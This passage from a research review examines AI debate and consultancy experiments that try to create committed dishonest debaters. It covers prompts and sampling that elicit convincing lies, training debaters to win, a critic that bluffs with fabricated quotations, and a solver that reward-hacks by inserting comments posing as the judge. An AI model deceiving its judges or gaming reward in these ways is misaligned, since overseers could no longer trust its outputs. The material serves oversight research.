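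In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) likewise let a model write its own solution and gave the critic no fixed answer to defend. One of their two prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against any solution. But with both prompts, the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The critic therefore received little reward for honestly agreeing with a correct solution, and again had an incentive to argue for a falsehood.

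### Sincere mistakes and deliberate lies

In Kenton and colleagues' open protocols, the model's "choice" is the answer it gives to a plain question. When that answer is wrong, the model has presumably made an honest mistake. A deceptive model would know the correct answer and choose another, perhaps one it expected the judge to believe. Judges followed wrong choices at a low rate in open debate, but this result doesn't show how they would respond to such a model.

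Roger made a similar distinction in a comment on the researchers' post about the study. He sees open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its errors, so he was not surprised that it did badly when the consultant was mistaken. He wanted to know whether a model that knows the answer would still argue for it after being trained to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues did not train their models, so their results do not answer his question.

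Supporters of the open protocols can reply that sincere error is the more common problem today. Gemini Pro 1.5 got between 12% and 29% of the questions wrong without being asked to deceive, and a judge who approved such answers during training would reinforce them. For studying these errors, open debate is a more relevant test than a contest in which half of the debaters must defend answers they reject. The argument is weaker for supervising a model that may be scheming, because how often a model makes honest mistakes does not indicate how well it could lie.

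Roger suggested an experiment that would let the consultant choose its side but still put pressure on its honesty. The consultant would write eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge found most convincing, even if it supported an answer the model believed was false. He considered this somewhat unrealistic because it gives the consultant perfect knowledge of the judge's reactions. The experiment would also depend on the model writing a strong case for the wrong answer in at least one of its eight attempts.

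## Whether prompts, question choice and sample selection produce a committed liar

A debate experiment needs a strong case for the wrong answer, and researchers can try to get one without retraining the model. They can pick questions on which a wrong answer is easy to defend, change the instructions, or request many arguments and keep the best. These methods are available to anyone with access to a commercial model, but they can only bring out behaviour the model is already capable of.

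### Questions that give the liar something to quote

Khan and colleagues kept only QuALITY questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and considered unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the hurried readers got right. They used the best distractor of the three wrong options. A wrong answer that fools people who skim a story usually has some support in the text, and a typical story of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) has many passages to choose from.

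In the story behind the debate about Teena, for example, Eddie does explain isotopes to her. The dishonest debater only had to give the conversation the wrong setting, so most of what it wrote was true. Khan and colleagues think models trained with RLHF seldom refuse to argue for a best distractor because the text contains quotations they can use.

Choosing questions on which lying is easy avoids the model's reluctance to lie but doesn't remove it. Models that will defend a wrong answer about a story still reveal that their answer is wrong when the question is about algebra. The results also cover only the chosen questions. Judges would probably be more accurate on ordinary questions, where a wrong answer has less support, but experimenters can't easily check this because dishonest debaters tend to concede on those questions.

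The same filter helps the honest debater, because if every careful reader found the correct answer, the story must contain good evidence for the debater to find. The filter also removes questions on which careful readers disagree, where a committed liar might be most effective. Even with the filter, Khan and colleagues judged the correct answer hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

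### Instructions that keep a debater on its side

To improve their prompts, Khan and colleagues read transcripts and judged debates themselves, looking for concessions and other faults. They then reworded the prompts and ran small tournaments between the versions, with the same model judging throughout.

The final prompt for debaters repeats the model's assignment several times. Before showing the model the story, the experimenters ask it to restate its position, but they write the reply themselves in the model's voice, saying that it understands and will argue for one answer and against the other. The debater then plans in its private scratchpad. In the first round it works out what background the judge needs, in the second it lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in the third it prepares a reply to the opponent's criticisms. Each request for a new argument names the assigned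 answer again.

Khan and colleagues tested three of these features by removing the scratchpad steps, the ready-made reply and a description of how the judge would score the debate, then adding them back one at a time. Each addition raised Claude 2.1's Elo rating. The ready-made reply notably helped the model by making it concede less. GPT-4-Turbo gained less, mostly from the scratchpad, and gained nothing from the scoring description.

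It is a little surprising that the ready-made reply worked so well. If Claude 2.1 firmly objected to lying, a sentence restating its assignment should not have changed much. Perhaps it made some of its concessions because it lost track of which side it was arguing after reading a long story.

Direct orders were less reliable. The models often conceded even when the prompt told them not to, and on MMLU and AQuA no prompt the researchers tried solved the problem. Rewording could also make the problem worse. One small change to the consultant's prompt added concessions on 3% of the questions, which could raise accuracy in consultancy by at most 1.5 percentage points, if all the concessions came from consultants with the wrong answer. But the researchers made many such edits, and some that worked for Claude 2 failed with GPT-4-Turbo. They ended up revising the prompts for both models at once,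 and anyone using these prompts with a newer model would have to check them again.

The consultants' instructions were also more forceful than the debaters'. Consultants had to remind themselves in every round how important it was not to concede, and they were told that winning "is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The prompt for ordinary debates contained neither instruction. Part of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from the wording, as with Kenton and colleagues' prompts.

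A second version of the experiment suggests that the wording about honesty was not decisive. Judges could question the debaters between rounds, and this time the debaters' prompt included the line about winning and honesty. Human judges were as accurate as in ordinary debates, and debate still beat consultancy. Model judges were less accurate, perhaps because the line made the debaters lie better or because the extra questions and answers confused the judges. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't show which was responsible.

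### Telling the debater that its answer is wrong

An experimenter could go further and tell the dishonest debater what it is doing and how to do it well. Khan and colleagues tried this by giving the debater with the wrong answer tips on how to deceive. Judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was incorrect. The researchers recommend identical prompts for both sides and give four reasons:

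1. If a model learns that its answer is wrong, or that it should deceive, it is more likely to defeat itself.
2. Different prompts may cause subtle differences in behaviour, which could reveal to the judge who is lying.
3. If researchers later train the debaters by rewarding them for convincing the judge, all copies should work from the same prompt.
4. In real use, nobody may know which answer is wrong, so nobody could decide which debater gets which prompt.

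Debate as a working method needs a common prompt in training and has no answer key in real use. Neither limit prevents a researcher who has the answers from using them to build the strongest possible liar for a test. A difference in style could distort the test by giving the liar away, but that would help the judge, so it could not explain the result if judges still did badly.

The claim that models confess when they learn their answer is wrong is the most serious objection to separate prompts. Yet the course project from spring 2024 told GPT-4 exactly that and saw almost no self-defeating behaviour on abstract algebra. It used four prompts in a row. With the invented hexagon question from earlier, where the wrong answer is 540 degrees, they would work like this:

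1. The model answers the question as well as it can, and finds 720 degrees.
2. The next prompt presents 540 as an incorrect answer and asks what mistakes could have led to it. The model might suggest counting three triangles instead of four, or using the total for a pentagon.
3. The model picks one mistake and describes in detail how it produces 540.
4. The model writes out the complete wrong solution, in the way a confident student would.

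The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the requests were so different. Khan and colleagues asked the model to deceive a judge. In the course project, the user already knew that the answer was wrong and wanted to see a student's error, as a teacher might, so the model had nobody to deceive. The four prompts also make the task easier, because a model that settles on a mistake before it starts writing doesn't have to force a correct calculation towards a wrong result halfway through.

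The subject matter may also have an effect. GPT-4 could solve the algebra questions by itself, so it could have worked out anything it learned from the prompts, whereas a debater on QuALITY might know that its answer is wrong only from its prompt.

The course project does not show that the resulting solutions would win debates. It began with full debates but dropped them, partly because the judge, GPT-3.5, was erratic. In one test, changing "think about" to "think thoroughly through" in the judge's prompt cut its correct verdicts from seven out of eight to two. Without debates, the project checked only whether the written solutions revealed the deception. In a debate, an honest opponent could point out the planted mistake, and the dishonest debater would have to defend it in the next round, which none of the four prompts prepares the model to do.

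The prompts also can't be used for both debaters as written. If the assigned answer is correct, the second prompt calls it wrong and asks for mistakes that don't exist. A shared prompt could instead ask for a plausible mistake only if the assigned answer differs from the model's own answer in the first step. This would give both debaters the same instructions without requiring an answer key. But the model would still know it was defending an answer it believed to be false, so researchers would have to check whether it started confessing again.

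Confessions may also be less of a problem with newer models, since GPT-4.5 lied well when Jones and colleagues openly permitted it to.

### Examples, criticism and extra drafts

Showing a debater examples of winning arguments did little to improve its play. Khan and colleagues put transcripts of earlier debates into the prompt, labelled the winner and loser of each, and included equal numbers of honest and dishonest winners. They then ran a tournament between four versions of Claude 2.1. The version given eight examples was rated slightly higher than the version given none, but the version given 32 was rated lower. The fourth version, which could choose from eight drafts, did far better than the other three. Because the ratings combine honest and dishonest play, they could have hidden an improvement in dishonest play if honest play got worse, but a large improvement would probably have shown.

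Criticism was not much more useful, although the researchers put a lot of work into it. Because feedback on a draft sometimes led debaters to concede, they changed the prompts for both the critic and the debater. The revised instructions

- repeated the assigned answer and told the debater not to concede,
- allowed the debater to ignore any criticism that would damage its case, and
- told the critic to suggest another strategy if the debater had conceded, or if the story contained no supporting quotation.

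These changes led to fewer concessions, but the extra step did little to make the strongest model more persuasive. When GPT-4-Turbo revised its argument using the best of 16 critiques, it won 50.4% of its debates against a copy that did not revise, and 43.4% against a copy that chose the best of four drafts.

Selection doesn't require the debater to cooperate every time, and in consultancy it helped the dishonest side most. In a small replication without selection, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original researchers' code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and only one draft per turn.

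| Judge accuracy | One draft (Fleming) | Best of 16 drafts (Khan and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 40% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 65% | 54% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 76% |
| Judge reads the story | 85% | 92.5% |

The 65% is the average of the two consultancy results that Fleming reports, 97.5% with the correct answer and 32.5% with the wrong one. (The write-up gives the average as 57.5%, which doesn't match these figures.)

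Even with a single draft, consultants with the wrong answer persuaded the judge in 27 of 40 cases. GPT-4-Turbo was thus a fairly good liar on these questions before any selection, which suggests that the choice of questions explains much of its success. Selection apparently made it better, since the judge believed Fleming's correct consultants 30 percentage points more often than the incorrect ones, compared with 8 points in the original experiment. This comparison is rough because it uses only 40 questions, but it agrees with the finding that extra drafts help incorrect consultants more than correct ones.

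Fleming found that judges in debate were 6.5 points more accurate without selection, whereas Khan and colleagues found that selection made judges more accurate. Fleming's figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Selection also adds to the cost, because the debater has to write dozens of drafts on every turn. Fleming's whole experiment, which did not use selection, took about four hours and cost about $60.

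### Scripted accusations

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) combined carefully chosen answers, detailed prompts and selection, and gave their debaters very little freedom over what to argue. The debates are about four short detective stories that the judge has not read. One debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses an innocent suspect.

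The researchers chose the innocent suspect much as others choose the best distractor. Readers of a mystery website had voted on who was guilty, and they took the innocent suspect with the highest number of guilty votes minus innocent votes. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, this gave the dishonest debater a good case. The thief, Fiona Duncan, had 1,040 guilty votes, and the innocent Colonel Barrow had 913. But in the other three stories, more readers had voted the chosen suspect innocent than guilty.

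GPT-4.1 then selected evidence for and against both suspects. It had access to the solution, which identified the innocent suspect, but the prompt still asked for the "strongest plausible accusation" against each. Against Barrow, it cited his baggy suit, whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace, and suggested that his clumsiness may have been a distraction. In his defence, it argued that such a clumsy man would have drawn attention to himself. The accusations against Barrow often use "could" and "may", but so do those against Fiona, so this caution doesn't look like reluctance to accuse an innocent man.

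A plan prescribed the debate almost sentence by sentence. Both debaters opened by describing the case, emphasising facts that favoured their side. In the next speech, the first sentence had to declare the suspect guilty, the second present the chosen facts, and the third explain why they pointed to guilt. The rebuttals followed a similar plan. Debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. A model that follows such a plan cannot concede and has little room to hedge. Another model checked the debates against a scoring guide from competitive debating, and the researchers regenerated any debate in which either side fell short.

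In the study, 369 people each judged one debate. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the dishonest debater won about half of the debates overall. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges picked the wrong answer in only 12% of debates.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the honest debater first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also arise because one pair of stories was harder than the other.

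The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a manipulative style can sway judges. In most debates, one side kept returning to a single fact from its opening, used logical fallacies, described ordinary evidence in technical jargon, or lengthened its case with a second reason. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. With human judges, these styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant by itself.

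The script that made the dishonest side argue properly also limited the honest side, so these results don't isolate the effect of a better dishonest debater. An honest debater in a QuALITY debate can search the whole story for a passage that disproves its opponent's latest claim, whereas here it had to use facts that GPT-4.1 had picked in advance. When the researchers gave one side a manipulative style, they rewrote only that side's speeches, so an honest debater never responded to the fallacies or jargon that the judge read. Liu and colleagues also had no judge decide the cases without a debate, so their study can't show whether debate helped or hurt.

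The honest side had useful evidence. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. An honest debater that could answer freely might have directed more judges to that evidence. Researchers could test this by scripting only the dishonest side, although judges might then recognise the liar by its stiffer style.

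## Whether training debaters to win removes the weakness

Training can change the arguments a model writes, whereas prompts and selection can only bring out those it already writes. If a model debates a copy of itself and the judge's verdict sets the reward, conceding a point lowers a debater's expected reward, so training should make concessions rarer. But a debater that concedes less and wins more may not be better at lying, and most experiments measure only win rates.

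### Why a concession earns the lowest reward

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes a simple reward of this kind. The judge is a language model that has to answer "A" or "B". It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each letter, and a higher score makes the letter more probable. The debater's reward is the logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other one. If p is the probability the judge gives to the debater's answer, counting only these two letters, this works out as

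reward = ln(p / (1 − p))

Take the invented hexagon question again, with a debater that has to defend 540 degrees. The probabilities are illustrative.

| What the debater does | Judge's probability for 540 | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concedes that the answer is 720 | 2% | −3.89 |
| Hedges | 15% | −1.73 |
| Argues hard and loses | 40% | −0.41 |
| Argues hard and wins | 60% | +0.41 |

The first three debaters all lose, so they would all get the same reward if only wins and losses counted. Under the logit reward, the debater that concedes scores much lower than the one that keeps arguing to the end.

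Each debater's reward is the negative of its opponent's, so a model's average reward over both sides is zero, however often it concedes. Training can still remove concessions because it compares different responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model concedes in half of its attempts to defend 540 and argues hard but loses in the other half. Its average reward on that prompt is −2.15. The arguments score 1.74 above the average and the concessions 1.74 below it, so training makes arguing more likely.

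Training debaters to win reinforces only what a model already tries, so it fails if the model refuses or concedes every time. Radhakrishnan therefore tested the untrained model first, and listed refusing to argue for the incorrect answer as one of the main failures to avoid.

At first the reward also included a score from a preference model, which predicts what human raters like. If raters prefer honest answers, this score could work against the rest of the reward. But Radhakrishnan found the score unnecessary, since the judge's logits alone gave similar results.

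### Claude 2 learns to debate

The debaters were fine-tuned from Claude 2 and argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance. Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 two-option questions and tested them on 500 others.

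The preliminary tests went well enough for training to begin, so outright refusal was evidently not a serious obstacle. The debaters may have had a milder form of the problem. According to *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), Radhakrishnan reported that debaters based on Claude 2 were too friendly towards the opposing side.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N selection added to the gain. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and got the impression that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend. A more committed dishonest debater would be expected to do this, but the sample was small, and the write-up does not report how many concessions the debaters made.

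In another experiment, the judge trained alongside the debaters, learning to predict the correct answers from their arguments. For comparison, a "blind" judge trained on the same questions without any arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge with arguments is an average over all debaters, from untrained to fully trained, so the rise of 4.6 points reflects a better judge, not better debaters. The arguments raised the untrained judge's score by about 6 points and the trained judge's by about 11. The blind judge did surprisingly well, which left debate less room to help than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where an unaided judge scored 48%.

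More persuasive debaters did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, unlike in Khan and colleagues' best-of-N experiments. Radhakrishnan thinks the most likely reason is the models' limited ability. Another possible reason is that training helped the dishonest side as much as the honest one.

### Winning more and lying better

An overall win rate does not distinguish improvement in honest play from improvement in dishonest play. Suppose a starting model debates a copy of itself and wins 75% of the time when it is honest and 25% when it is dishonest. Two trained versions then debate the starting model.

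| Debater | Wins when honest | Wins when dishonest | Overall | Judge accuracy in self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Version that improved only when honest | 95% | 25% | 60% | 95% |
| Version that improved only when dishonest | 75% | 45% | 60% | 55% |

Both trained versions win 60% of their debates, but the judge is nearly always right with one and does little better than guess with the other. If judge accuracy stays flat while the win rate rises, the debaters must have improved about equally at arguing for right and wrong answers. By this reasoning, Radhakrishnan's trained debaters probably got better at winning with wrong answers.

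A dishonest debater that wins more often after training may have only stopped conceding, without getting better at lying. Dishonest concessions raise judge accuracy, so fewer of them should lower it. If accuracy rises during training despite this, the honest side must have improved by more than enough to make up for the lost concessions.

### Copying people who fight for wrong answers

A reward for winning can't teach a model much until the model is able to debate, and one way to get it there is to have it imitate good debaters. Khan and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debates, but the results were disappointing. The model may have been too weak, since samarnesen observes that GPT-3.5 struggled with the basics of citing evidence in their transcripts. Imitation also has no reward for winning, so it can teach a model how debaters write but not which of its own arguments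 would persuade a judge.

The researchers at New York University had more success with imitation as a first step. samarnesen reports that before fine-tuning, the open models Llama 2 and Mixtral wrote like school debaters, greeting the judge, staying vague and often running out of space before reaching their main argument. Fine-tuning on 102 transcripts from Michael and colleagues' human debates made them briefer, more combative and better at using evidence.

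Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added a second stage in which the model learned from its own debates. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, that could read a whole story. In the first stage, it learned to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 from the human debates and 2,010 from Khan and colleagues' strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo using the best of 32 drafts. Each debate has one debater on each side, so before the model received any reward, it had presumably seen more than a thousand speeches by dishonest debaters defending a wrong answer.

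In one printed transcript, the debate is over whether a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. The original Llama model addresses the judge as "Ladies and gentlemen" on both sides and never quotes the story. It doesn't concede on either side, so its weakness here looks like a lack of skill rather than a reluctance to argue.

After both stages of training, the debaters quote the story constantly. The man has rehearsed several proposals, one of which asks his girlfriend to be "provisionally mine". The debater arguing for permanent marriage quotes another, in which he says he will need a wife "for at least a year or two", and presents it as proof of long-term commitment. The opposing debater claims that this quotation is not in the story, then quotes the same sentence. Neither concedes, and both make claims that the text contradicts.

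### Learning from pairs of speeches

In the second stage, Arnesen and colleagues had the model debate itself as follows.

1. One of the two debaters is the target. It writes two different opening speeches for its answer, while its opponent writes one.
2. Each opening leads to a separate continuation of the debate, in which the target again writes two speeches. This produces four complete debates.
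3. The judge reads each debate and gives a probability for the target's answer.
4. A closing speech gets the probability from its own debate as its score. An opening speech gets the average from the two debates that contain it.

This gives three pairs of speeches to compare, one of openings and two of closings. The researchers made each side the target once on each of 1,252 questions, which produced 7,512 pairs. They repeated the procedure with the improved model and trained on both sets.

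They then used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to write the better of two responses. Ordinary DPO uses only the information about which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

target = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C1 − C2)))

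C1 and C2 are the two speeches' scores, and γ, set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference between them counts. If one speech argues hard and scores 0.40 while the other concedes and scores 0.05, the target is about 92%. If the scores are 0.40 and 0.35, the target is 59%.

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so when that answer is wrong, the method compares two attempts to defend it. The model learns to prefer the stronger attempt even when both lose. The method is therefore well suited to removing weak dishonest play, as long as the model sometimes writes a stronger speech.

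Arnesen and colleagues also tried the logit as the reward, as Radhakrishnan had done. The resulting model beat the one that had only imitated speeches, but it won just 42% of its debates against a model trained on the plain probability. A logit reward penalizes concessions more heavily. Moving from 2% to 15% raises it by 2.2 and moving from 40% to 60% by only 0.8, whereas the second move raises a plain probability reward more. The heavier penalty may have helped little because few concessions remained by this stage, though the comparison can't confirm this.

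### A small gain for the judge

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, fine-tuned on verdicts by human judges. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were wrong. The judge was never trained on transcripts from the new debaters, and the debaters were not rewarded for making it accurate.

On 433 test questions, the model that had only imitated speeches won 31% of its debates against the other versions. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against the other versions, including 82.5% of those against the imitation-only model. Judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained model (p < 10^−6). Training in this experiment gave the same kind of trend as best-of-N, although the gain was small.

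To find out where debate's benefit came from, the researchers compared it with three kinds of consultancy.

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | One consultant's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by consultants who never saw each other's | 75% |
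| Debate | Speeches by debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

Debate thus beats ordinary consultancy mostly because the judge hears a case for both answers. Debates with one speech per side and no replies were also as accurate as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions. In the group's earlier single-speech experiments, samarnesen found no significant difference between debate and double consultancy.

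A weak baseline can exaggerate debate's benefit even when nobody trains the debaters. Elasky and colleagues varied the judge's size and prompt, and found that scores changed little with debate but considerably with consultancy. With a larger judge and a simpler prompt, debate led consultancy by 7.3 points of macro-F1, less than they had originally measured. They concluded that a low consultancy score had inflated the original lead.

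### Did the dishonest side improve?

Arnesen and colleagues' win rates combine the honest and dishonest sides. Self-play accuracy rose, so the honest side improved more, but the dishonest side probably improved too. Suppose accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which fits their average of 77%. The honest side's advantage would then have grown by 39 Elo points, from about 191 to 230. If the model improved by 100 points on average across both sides, its honest rating rose by about 120 and its dishonest rating by about 80. The dishonest rating would not have risen only if the average improvement was 20 points or less, which seems unlikely for a model that won 82.5% of its matches against its earlier self.

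For consultants, the published figures allow a more direct calculation. Let R be the share of cases in which the judge believes a consultant with the right answer, and W the share for a consultant with the wrong one. Each kind makes up half of the cases, so

consultant's win rate = (R + W) / 2

judge accuracy = (R + 1 − W) / 2

The consultants' win rate rose from 36% before the second stage of training to about 50% afterwards. Accuracy showed no clear change, so we can use 68% for both calculations. Solving the equations shows that R, the win rate of consultants with right answers, rose from 54% to 68%, and W, the win rate of those with wrong answers, rose from 18% to 32%. Both rates rose by 14 points, which almost doubled W.

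The consultants' methods suggest that they had learned to please one judge more than to construct good lies. The final consultant model used 70% fewer quotations than the first (a difference that was barely significant), and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first. Debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, perhaps because an unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's evidence. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, without any special training, judge the same models. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

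A judge can have weaknesses that require no skill to exploit. samarnesen describes a test in which the researchers added a sentence to the beginning and end of the dishonest debater's speeches, restating the question and presenting the wrong answer as correct. This raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. A debater that discovered the trick during training would win more often without making a better case. The effect disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the judge.

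Arnesen and colleagues do not report a concession rate, but one of their analyses puts a rough limit on it. They asked the imitation-only model which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose correctly on 66% of the questions. Judges of debates were right on 82.5% of those questions and 65.7% of the others. Suppose the model concedes in a share c of debates, always in favour of the answer it prefers, and the judge always accepts this. If A is the judge's accuracy in the remaining debates, then

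accuracy when the model prefers the right answer = c + (1 − c)A

accuracy when it prefers the wrong answer = (1 − c)A

The difference between the two is c, so debaters could have conceded in at most about 17% of debates. The true figure is probably much lower, because questions that the model gets wrong are likely to be harder for the judge too. The model's preference is also only a rough guide to what it believes, since it had not been trained to answer questions. But if these debaters had often conceded to the answer they preferred, judges would have done far worse than 65.7% on questions where that answer was wrong. Judge accuracy on both groups of questions also rose as the debaters trained, so they apparently got better at arguing for correct answers that the model itself would not have chosen.

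### A critic that stops conceding

All these trained debaters relied on a story the judge couldn't see. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, tested training on competition-style mathematics with nothing hidden from the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model provides the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

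One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and each player's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

Early in training, the critic frequently conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did. This is the clearest direct observation that training to win removes concessions, though the behaviour is not quite the same as in a debate with assigned sides. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, so some of its early concessions followed instructions. The reward overrode those instructions, and the critic ended up equally adversarial with either prompt. Since the solver was right about three-quarters of the time at its best, a critic that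 almost never conceded must usually have been attacking correct solutions.

These attacks mostly failed against the solver's correct answers. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to complain about ambiguous wording, such as a problem that didn't specify real or complex numbers. These complaints occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority. The judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones as before.

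Without a critic, the judge's verdicts got steadily worse. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as an approving critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. These comments did not appear when the solver trained with a critic. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. The more important difference in practice was that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one.

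### When the critic wins by bluffing

These results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost all problems, so it must have been winning against many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless researchers restrict them. They note that a similar experiment on easier problems ended with the critic winning through spurious objections, although the solver still became more accurate.

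A weaker judge had a similar effect. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. The judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, which is some evidence that refutation helps when the judge can't check the mathematics alone. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

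The critic in these runs was willing to mislead, but its lies were crude and worked because the judge could not check them. A trained debater's success can therefore reflect the judge's limitations more than the debater's skill at deception.

A separate experiment suggests that convincing a judge of the truth can be harder to learn than recognising it. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

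### A solver that stops lying

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the solver dishonest by telling it to solve each problem privately, plan a subtle error, and present a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Before training, it did this badly. It jumped to answers that its own working did not support and sometimes revealed its instructions, as in the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". This fairly recent model showed the same self-defeating behaviour that Khan and colleagues had seen on mathematical questions two years earlier.

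Training to win removed the weakness because the solver stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, not because it became a better liar. It ended up about as accurate as a solver with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problems correctly was the easier way to win. With the weakened judge, a critic instructed to mislead kept fabricating errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing many of them.

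The solver could abandon its wrong answer because only a prompt held it to that answer. In the experiments by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues, the debater earned its reward only when the judge chose its assigned answer, so a model assigned the wrong answer could not win by switching to the truth. Training debaters that are free to choose their answers can make honest answers more common, as proponents of debate hope. To train a debater to stay committed to a wrong answer, researchers have to tie its reward to that answer.

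## Whether helpful-only models and models trained to mislead give a harder test

An experimenter who wants a committed dishonest debater can also use a different model. One option is a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse dishonest requests. Another is a model trained specifically to give convincing wrong answers.

### The case for helpful-only debaters

A helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart should know roughly the same facts and write about equally well, so comparing them on the same questions would help show whether weak dishonest play comes from reluctance or inability. Khan and colleagues expected helpful-only models to do better on MMLU and AQuA, but they did not report testing this.

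Another reason to try such models is how some researchers hope to use debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe. In this sketch, the developer starts with a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tunes it through debate. That model would lack the training that makes current debaters concede, so experiments on current debaters may be a poor guide to how it would behave.

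Helpful-only training may not remove all of a model's reluctance to argue for a wrong answer, because it still rewards answers that raters like, and raters presumably prefer correct ones. A helpful-only debater would probably refuse less often, but it might still return to the right answer partway through a calculation.

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, avoids this problem but is awkward to use because it has not learned to follow instructions. A debater has to quote in the right format, keep to a word limit and answer its opponent. Khan and colleagues considered using GPT-4-Base to measure how confident a judge should be, but its position bias was so strong that it always predicted answer A.

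### Who can run the test

Searches of papers and laboratory reports from 2025 and 2026 found no debate or consultancy experiment with helpful-only debaters, though one may exist. Recent studies mostly use publicly released models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3.5, and *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. In an informal experiment, *When the smarter AI lies better*, the judge often believed a deceptive open-weight model, but that model was about 50 times the size of its honest opponent, which could explain the result.

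Limited access probably explains much of this gap. Developers have good reason not to release a model that follows harmful instructions, so few people outside the companies can use helpful-only versions of the leading models, and outsiders couldn't easily replicate an experiment that used one. Replication is particularly important here because small changes to a prompt can alter how often debaters concede.

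Open-weight models are the practical alternative. Arnesen and colleagues built their debaters from one and published the training details, which they list as one difference from the work of Khan and colleagues. But their starting model was small and already instruction-trained, so their experiment doesn't show how a leading model would argue without safety training.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

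The closest substitute comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to write solutions that people could easily check. They also needed convincing wrong solutions to do this, so they trained the model to write both kinds.

A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Both were GPT-4-family models that the researchers had lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, and the paper mentions no safety training. Training went similarly when the researchers started from a base model without this fine-tuning.

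Each round of training went as follows.

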